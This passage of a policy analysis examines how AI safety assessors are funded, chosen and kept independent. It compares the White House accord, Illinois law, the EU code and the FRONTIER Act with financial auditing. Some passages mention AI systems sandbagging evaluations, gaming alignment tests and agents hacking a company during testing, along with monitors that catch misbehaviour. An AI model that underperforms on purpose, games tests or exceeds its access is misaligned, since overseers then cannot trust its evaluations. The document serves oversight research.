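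Whether this disqualifies Accenture depends on the test of independence. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could well pass on financial dependence, because it is large enough to survive losing all its business with Anthropic. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would bar an embedded evaluator from having any other significant business with the developer, and Accenture plainly fails that test. The second test is better suited to the problem, because a consultancy may want to keep a partner happy without depending on it, and the manager responsible for the partnership may depend on it heavily even if the company does not.

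Accenture could reduce the conflict of interest by letting Faculty's evaluators decide what their reports say and by giving no one who sells Claude a say in the evaluators' pay or promotion. Similar questions will arise if Anthropic's early discussions with Hugging Face lead to an agreement, because Hugging Face's shareholders include Google and Amazon, which are also among Anthropic's largest investors.

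Some testers work for the users of AI instead. Curi cites Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for its clients. Such a tester doesn't need to please a developer, but it usually gets only the same access as any other customer.

### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund the British and American institutes, so politicians can cut their budgets but developers cannot do so directly. Politicians can also change what an institute looks for. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later the American government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither change shows that officials altered a verdict on any model, but politicians can narrow what an institute examines even if its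 verdicts are honest.

Governments also want things from AI companies. Britain signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to explore using their technology in public services, while its institute was testing both companies' models. This resembles Accenture's double role, though the people who test the models are more separate from those who make the deals. In the United States, Curi found that the White House preferred to let the industry police itself. If an American institute reported that voluntary measures had failed, it would contradict the policy of the government that runs it.

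The institutes also depend on companies for access. No British law obliges a developer to submit a model for testing before release, so Britain's institute has to stay on good terms with companies, much as METR does. But a company would find it harder to quarrel with a government than with a charity like METR.

### SaferAI and a claim about its funders

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades AI companies on how they manage risk. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI scores twelve companies on 65 criteria and that Anthropic consistently comes first. The article names Tallinn as SaferAI's main funder. It also reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and advises on the rating method, and that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy.

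Anthropic's 2021 announcement confirms that Tallinn led its funding round. The other claims rest on the newsletter, which is careless with figures. It gives $336 million first as Coefficient Giving's funding for AI safety since 2017, and later as its total giving to all causes since 2011. It then describes the Anthropic founders' pledge, which it values at up to $37.8 billion, as roughly seven times that sum, but $37.8 billion is more than a hundred times $336 million. Its account of SaferAI is therefore a lead to follow up, not an established fact.

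Even if every claim is true, SaferAI's ratings of Anthropic are low. According to the same article, SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, and then to the equivalent of 1.7. But a rater could mark every company harshly and still favour one of them in the ranking, which is the part that newspapers and customers remember. The Future of Life Institute also ranked Anthropic first in 2025, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because Tallinn co-founded that institute too.

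SaferAI publishes its method, so someone with no link to Tallinn or Anthropic could score the same companies on the same criteria and compare the results. This would be far more informative than more research into the assessors' personal connections, but it isn't possible for assessments that rely on confidential evidence.

Donations can be precarious. According to the same article, Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how to keep AI systems under control, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million and survived on its reserves. The article also estimates that Coefficient provides 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. An assessor that refuses developers' money may therefore end up depending on one donor instead of one company.

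### FrontierMath

The clearest documented case of undisclosed funding in AI evaluation involves a mathematics test, not a safety test. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very difficult problems written by professional mathematicians. The previous best models solved about 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%.

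Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the test until around the time of o3's launch, because its contract had prevented it from doing so earlier. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Some of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know who was paying or who would see their work. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

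No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this promise. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10%, lower than the result OpenAI had announced. The gap has innocent explanations, since the announced result came from a different version with more computing power, on a somewhat different selection of problems. The episode harmed Epoch's credibility more than the funding alone would have, because readers had judged the first announcement without knowing that the company being tested had paid for the test.

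Epoch published an account of what OpenAI owned and could see, promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part, and reserved about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. When it added a harder tier in 2025, also funded by OpenAI, it withheld 20 problems and their solutions from the company.

Holding back problems is a safeguard, since a model that had memorised answers should do worse on the ones its developer never saw. But the check is weak when the sets are small. If a model scores around 25% on 250 shared problems and 50 reserved ones, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points, so only a larger gap would be good evidence of memorisation.

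This matters directly to safety assessment because METR now works with Epoch. The two organisations built a benchmark called MirrorCode, which METR drew on in its study of four companies. The case also shows the main weakness of checking public records, which is that they can be incomplete. The first version of Epoch's paper did not mention OpenAI's funding because a contract prevented it.

### How many assessors there are, and who moves between them

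Nobody publishes a complete count of assessors or of the developers that use them. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as developers with which it has piloted risk assessments. The same few assessors recur in developers' reports, chiefly METR, Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio and the two government institutes. Developers and assessors therefore both have few alternatives. A developer that fell out with METR would struggle to find an equally respected replacement, which gives METR some protection.

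METR has even fewer alternatives, though, and refusing payment does not reduce its dependence on developers' cooperation. All twelve model evaluations that METR lists as partnerships cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Nine include OpenAI's models and five include Anthropic's, with two covering both. If OpenAI had refused to cooperate from the beginning, METR would have had to do without most of this work or wait until the models were public.

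Staff move in both directions, as some of the better-known cases show.

| Person | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI | Founder of METR |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | METR |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | UK AI Security Institute |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute |
| Jasmine Wang | UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research | OpenAI |
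| Paul Christiano | US AI Safety Institute | Board of OpenAI's foundation |

These cases show that people move between developers and assessors, but not how often, because nobody has counted those who stayed. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that former employees of frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. This is a fair defence of people who leave developers, since someone who helped to train a model knows where its weaknesses are likely to be and may have left because of doubts about the company.

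Employees who leave an AI company often keep some of the stock they earned, which can create a conflict of interest if they join an assessor. A former employee with most of their savings in Anthropic stock would have a stronger financial interest in a mild report on the company than any donor to METR. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity, so that person would have to sell their shares first. Moves from an assessor to a developer are harder to regulate, because the incentive to be lenient begins when the assessor starts to hope for a job, and there is no record of it until the company makes an offer.

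### Whether funding predicts findings

In a 2017 review for the medical research network Cochrane, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues combined studies of drug and device trials and found that trials sponsored by manufacturers were about 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other trials. There appears to be no comparable study of AI safety assessments.

It would be difficult to compare METR's verdicts with and without a developer's involvement. On METR's list, the evaluations without it all cover Chinese models with downloadable weights, while the partnerships cover American models whose weights can't be downloaded. If the verdicts differed, nobody could tell whether the cause was the developers' cooperation or the models themselves.

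A better study would compare reports by paid and unpaid assessors on the same models and the same risks. Readers would grade how favourable each report was without knowing who had paid for it. The study would need many more assessments than the present record contains. If 50% of unpaid assessments were favourable and paid ones were 34% more likely to be (67%), a researcher would need roughly 130 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

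## Rules for choosing, paying and protecting auditors

Governments and companies are writing rules for outside assessors before anyone has measured whether payment biases AI assessments. Evidence from other fields can still help in judging these rules. The main things to compare are who picks the assessor, who pays, what the developer must let the assessor inspect, who may edit the report, what the public sees and who checks the assessor.

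### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page voluntary agreement that six companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company runs internal controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls operate as intended, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

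Under deadlines the White House published on December 3, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for its controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have four weeks to choose an auditor, which favours assessors they already know, and they may choose one before settling the standards it will check.

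The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". A company's controls can work as designed while its model remains dangerous, so customers could mistake a finding that the controls work for a finding that the model is safe. This mistake would be hard to correct without the auditor's report, and none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes publishing it.

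The main objection to the accord came from people who sell audits. Avani Desai, chief executive of the accredited AI assurance provider Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also calls for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Such rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless rivals. Both firms would probably gain business if the accord required professional accreditation.

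Their commercial interest matters little in judging the complaint, which anyone can check against a two-page text, but it matters more in judging the remedy. Accreditation could exclude a firm that had helped design the controls under review, which is one of Desai's examples, but it could also exclude a small nonprofit with better technical skills than any accounting firm. For now, Anthropic could probably meet the commitment by naming either METR, which takes no fee, or Accenture, which also sells Anthropic's models.

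### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York, which have similar safety laws, do not require them. From January 1, 2028, developers of the largest models must hire a third-party auditor each year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal compliance controls.

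The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must receive everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises. The lead auditor signs the report, which puts that person's reputation at risk as well as the firm's. The report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used.

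Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are entitled only to the redacted report, so they may be no better able than the public to judge whether a redaction was necessary.

When developers must publish a report every year, a missing report is more informative. Revenue and computing power are firmer criteria for who is covered than those in New York City's law on hiring tools, which largely lets employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. A developer could still dismiss an auditor before the report is finished if criticism seemed likely, and the audit provisions don't require it to disclose the dismissal.

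The Act does not define the "financial interest" it bans. The ban clearly covers shares, but a court might have to decide whether it covers other business ties, such as Accenture's joint sales agreement with Anthropic. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even for the smallest company the law covers, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

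The auditor checks only whether the developer did what the law and its own safety framework require, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. Nobody licenses or inspects the auditors, so a developer could also look for one that interprets "substantially complied" generously.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate these models, as well as testing the models themselves.

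A developer may skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. The developer initially judges whether either exception applies. The first exception is more worrying, because a developer that underestimates a new model's risk may also conclude that nobody else needs to test it.

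The code has stronger rules for evaluation after release. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find. A developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, which gives it time to fix a weakness without letting it suppress the finding. Developers still set the criteria for admitting evaluators.

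Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate a model, and to appoint independent experts to do the work, without letting the developer pick the assessor. This power will matter only if the Commission uses it and can find experts who don't rely on the same developer for other work.

### Licensed verification organisations

Hadfield and Clark's idea of licensed private regulators has moved into legislation. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, describes a voluntary version in which AI companies opt in to gain trust and legal clarity. AI Frontiers reports that a California bill along these lines failed in 2026, while Connecticut created a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it.

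The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety measures were adequate. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on July 23 and pending in committee.

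Several provisions address weaknesses in the Illinois law. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not get a finding softened before officials saw it. Officials could read the full text to judge whether a redaction was too broad. They could also order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings, much as Gujarat's regulator had colleges repeat auditors' measurements.

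The licensing rules also give verifiers a reason to report faults. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Keeping quiet to please a client would therefore put its licence at risk. Verifiers might also protect themselves by reporting every conceivable fault, so officials would have to watch for reports that buried serious warnings among trivial ones.

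Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, and the bill makes this conflict of interest worse by protecting verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Injured people or their families could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Few organisations might accept the work without some protection, since one lawsuit could destroy them. But with this protection, a lenient verifier's main risk is losing its licence. If a licence is worth $50 million and officials have a 2% chance of discovering a suppressed fault, the expected loss is $1 million, which is less than the value of a $2 million client. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is $2.5 million, which is more than the client is worth.

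A favourable verdict would also depend on how useful the model is, because the bill defines risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a higher risk than a less useful one that failed. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an op-ed from Fathom in the Washington Examiner, compared verification under an earlier draft of the bill to an independent crash test. Crash-test engineers, however, measure damage to a car and don't have to decide whether the car is useful enough to justify the damage.

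If Congress passed the bill, it would displace much of the Illinois law. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It contains a federal compliance audit very similar to Illinois's, so states would mainly lose the freedom to set stricter requirements. Some in the industry think the federal rules already go too far. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

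| | White House accord | Illinois law | EU code and AI Act | Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the assessor | The company | The company | Usually the company; the Commission can appoint its own experts | The company, from a licensed group |
| Who pays | The company | The company, whatever the result | Usually the company | The company, under rules still to be written |
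| What the company must open | No access terms reported | Materials the auditor reasonably needs | The model, including versions with fewer safeguards | Unredacted records, systems and staff |
| Who may edit | No terms reported | The company may redact and must give reasons | The company can usually delay findings for up to 30 business days | The company may redact the public version; officials can review the cuts |
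| What the public sees | No duty to publish reported | A summary and a redacted report | Summaries where needed, and what evaluators publish | A summary and a redacted report |
| Who checks the assessor | Nobody named | Nobody named | No licensing body | The Commerce Department, with a yearly review of the market by Congress's watchdog |

### What financial auditors must do

American law has much stricter rules for the auditors of public companies. Congress passed many of them in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and investors learned that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so losing Enron would have cost Andersen more than twice the audit fee.

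| Rule for financial auditors | How well it fits AI |
|---|---|
| The auditor may not own shares in the client | Well, if it also covers shares that staff kept from earlier jobs |
| The auditor may not sell the client certain other services, such as designing its financial systems | Well, though it would exclude some consultancies |
| Independent directors, not managers, hire and oversee the auditor | Well, where the board is truly independent |
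| The lead partner must hand over after five years | Partly, because few people have the skills and models change within months |
| An auditor who joins a client in a senior finance role can cost the old firm the audit for a year | Well in principle, but it would restrict a small pool of experts |
| The company must promptly disclose that it has changed auditors, and any recent disagreements with the old one | Very well, because it exposes opinion shopping |
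| A public board inspects audit firms | Well for their procedures, less well for their verdicts |

The rule on disclosing a change of auditor would be especially easy to copy. It would close the gap in Illinois that could let a developer quietly dismiss a critical auditor.

Inspection has the best evidence behind it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries that barred the board's inspectors. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the theory that auditors report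 more faults when they are more likely to be caught ignoring them.

But inspection has not made audits reliable. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors pick many audits because those audits look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Inspectors can also be captured. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the board and used leaked lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

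AI assessors have no equivalent of the detailed rules that financial auditors apply, but an inspector could still check whether the assessors had the access they claimed and followed their own plan. The inspector could also compare drafts from before and after the developer commented, which is the most direct way to find out whether the developer's influence softened the report.

### Assurance levels

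Brundage and colleagues want audits to state how much confidence they provide. They recommend their first level of assurance as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the second level, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation instead of individual models. An audit's findings would also lapse automatically once their key assumptions no longer held.

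To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and his co-authors recommend requiring disclosure of financial relationships and setting standard terms of engagement that would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures, and companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Brundage founded AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. His many co-authors include people at Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which could all gain work if audits became routine. According to the paper, not every author endorses every claim.

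An assurance level mostly describes what auditors did and saw, which may differ from what they can detect. In the blind game on sandbagging, auditors who could retrain the models still misjudged most of them. Nobody has measured whether a second-level audit is much more likely than a first-level one to catch a deceptive model, though a customer might assume it is. Assessors could make the levels more meaningful by publishing how often they found planted faults with the access each level provides.

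### Liability insurance

The essay in AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead of a certificate. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would have to pay for the resulting harm, so it would have a financial reason to assess the developer accurately. The insurers who supported Underwriters Laboratories had a similar reason to want strict tests of electrical goods.

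The Institute for Law and AI adds that insurers sometimes invest in safety that their customers would neglect. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, but its owner has little reason to pay for that. A company that insures every house on the street benefits from the neighbours' protection too. An insurer that covered several AI developers might likewise pay for research or tests that no single developer would fund.

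Insurance works less well for the worst disasters, because an insurer's loss stops at the limit of the policy. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion, and a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of damage and a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion. The insurer expects to pay $5 million for the smaller accident and $1 million for the larger one, so it has more reason to prevent the smaller one, even though the expected harm from the larger is 200 times greater.

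Insurers may also refuse to take part. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes policies that exclude AI and a lack of data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. CSIS recommends preparing a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers could not absorb. That might bring insurers back, but it would also move the cost of the worst errors to taxpayers and give insurers less reason to be strict. CSIS also recommends licensed verifiers, which suggests that insurance would work better alongside outside assessment than in place of it.

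### Random assignment and pooled fees

Both licensing and financial audit law let the company or its board choose the assessor. A public body could instead assign assessors at random and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into. This combination, along with repeat measurements, produced the large improvement in Gujarat.

The United States nearly tried something similar for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate passed an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have had a board assign agencies to rate complex new bonds. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never adopted it. The levy that funds the accounting oversight board shows that pooled funding, at least, is practical. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee to pay for a federal register, so a larger fee could also pay assessors.

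How much random assignment would improve sign-offs depends on who is in the pool. If half of assessors are strict and half are lenient, as in the earlier examples, a developer that can choose will pick a lenient one, whose sign-off raises a reader's confidence from 80% to 83%. With random assignment, a sign-off would raise it to about 88%. If the fund's managers admitted only strict assessors, it would rise to 95%. Selecting the pool therefore matters more than assigning assessors from it at random, and developers would have a strong reason to lobby whoever selects it.

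Developers could reasonably object to opening their most sensitive systems to a team they had not vetted and that might know little about the relevant risk. The public body could vet every team in advance and draw only from those with the right expertise. For some risks, though, there may be only two or three suitable teams in the world, so choosing among them at random would change little. Pooled fees would still help, because a team would no longer lose income by offending a developer.

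### Protection for uninvited researchers

A researcher can test a public model without the developer's invitation, but most developers' terms of service forbid attempts to defeat safeguards, so the researcher could lose their account or face a legal threat. US copyright law also forbids bypassing technical protections, but an exemption for AI safety research would not stop a company from closing an account. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend such an exemption, partly because the obstacles that researchers described came from companies' control over their own platforms.

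Brundage and colleagues propose targeted safe harbours, which protect good-faith researchers and auditors who follow established practices. The EU code contains a limited version for independent evaluators. An attacker could claim to be a researcher after being caught, but a safe harbour can reduce this danger by requiring researchers to report weaknesses to the developer first, leave users' data alone and avoid publishing working attacks before a fix is available.

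These protections would be most useful for testing safeguards, because outsiders can often find a jailbreak with ordinary access. They would help little with the risks METR studies inside companies, because uninvited researchers cannot see the unreleased models or the systems that monitor them. But they would give the public findings from researchers whom no developer had chosen or paid, which could be used to check what invited assessors had said about released models.

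### Publishing evidence instead of verdicts

Cotra questions whether outside verdicts should be the main goal. She argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young to support them, partly because a model that does well on an alignment test may have learned to game it. She wants outsiders to work more like scientists by forming hypotheses about risk, looking for many kinds of evidence, and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they would not have to trust its judgement on a hard scientific question.

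She expects three benefits. Competitors could learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is socially and legally difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the companies, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster progress, could help set standards. And the public could evaluate the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to benefit from hiring a friendly one. Public scrutiny helps against nearly every form of capture, because a biased conclusion is easier to spot when readers can see the evidence and reasoning behind it.

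Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that publication cannot be enough. Many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, and most readers would need an expert to interpret them. Publication could also give criminals a working attack or show rivals how to speed up their AI research. A developer that knew every detail of a test could train its next model to pass it. In other industries, auditors examine confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

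Cotra concedes that evaluators have limited time and must allow redactions to protect intellectual property. METR's report on how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader could still interpret the evidence almost as well as she could. That is much less true of METR's later study of research at Anthropic, because much of the evidence was both secret and ambiguous. That study most needed independent judgement, but it also had the strongest case for secrecy.

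The disagreement is smaller for other kinds of evidence. Describing how a model misbehaved, how often monitors caught it and how the company responded usually gives little help to attackers or rivals, so assessors could publish this by default. When evidence must stay secret, a second expert team could at least check the first team's interpretation. Verdicts would remain useful to people who must decide now, such as a hospital choosing a model, but they would be stronger evidence if other researchers could check them for mistakes.

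### The evidence for each rule

Most of the evidence for these rules comes from other industries, and no controlled study has tested any of the rules on assessors of frontier models.

| Rule | Capture channel it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled fees and repeat checks | Choice of assessor and money | Strong for pollution audits in Gujarat, but only as a package |
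| Public inspection of assessors | Low chance of exposure | Moderate, from financial auditing |
| Disclosure of every engagement and dismissal | Opinion shopping and silence | Moderate; experiments and film releases suggest that people underestimate what silence means |
| Bans on shares and other business with the developer | Money | Moderate but indirect; bond ratings rose when issuers began to pay, and New York garages with more rivals passed more cars |
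| Rotation of individual assessors | Social ties | Weak to moderate; returning factory auditors recorded 4% fewer violations |
| Cooling-off periods between jobs | Career hopes | Weak; mostly theory and individual cases |
| Reports sent to government and developer at once | Control over publication | Untested, though the mechanism is simple |
| Guaranteed access for assessors | Access dependence | Untested for frontier AI |
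| Safe harbours for uninvited researchers | Access dependence | Weak; mostly reasoning from computer security |
| Compulsory liability insurance | Money, by making the assessor pay for errors | Suggestive history in electrical testing; doubtful for the largest catastrophes |
| Publication of evidence by default | Control over publication and shared outlook | Case evidence only; outsiders can find faults in reasoning they can read |
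| Assurance levels | None directly, though they make shallow access visible | Untested; more access has not always led auditors to find more faults |
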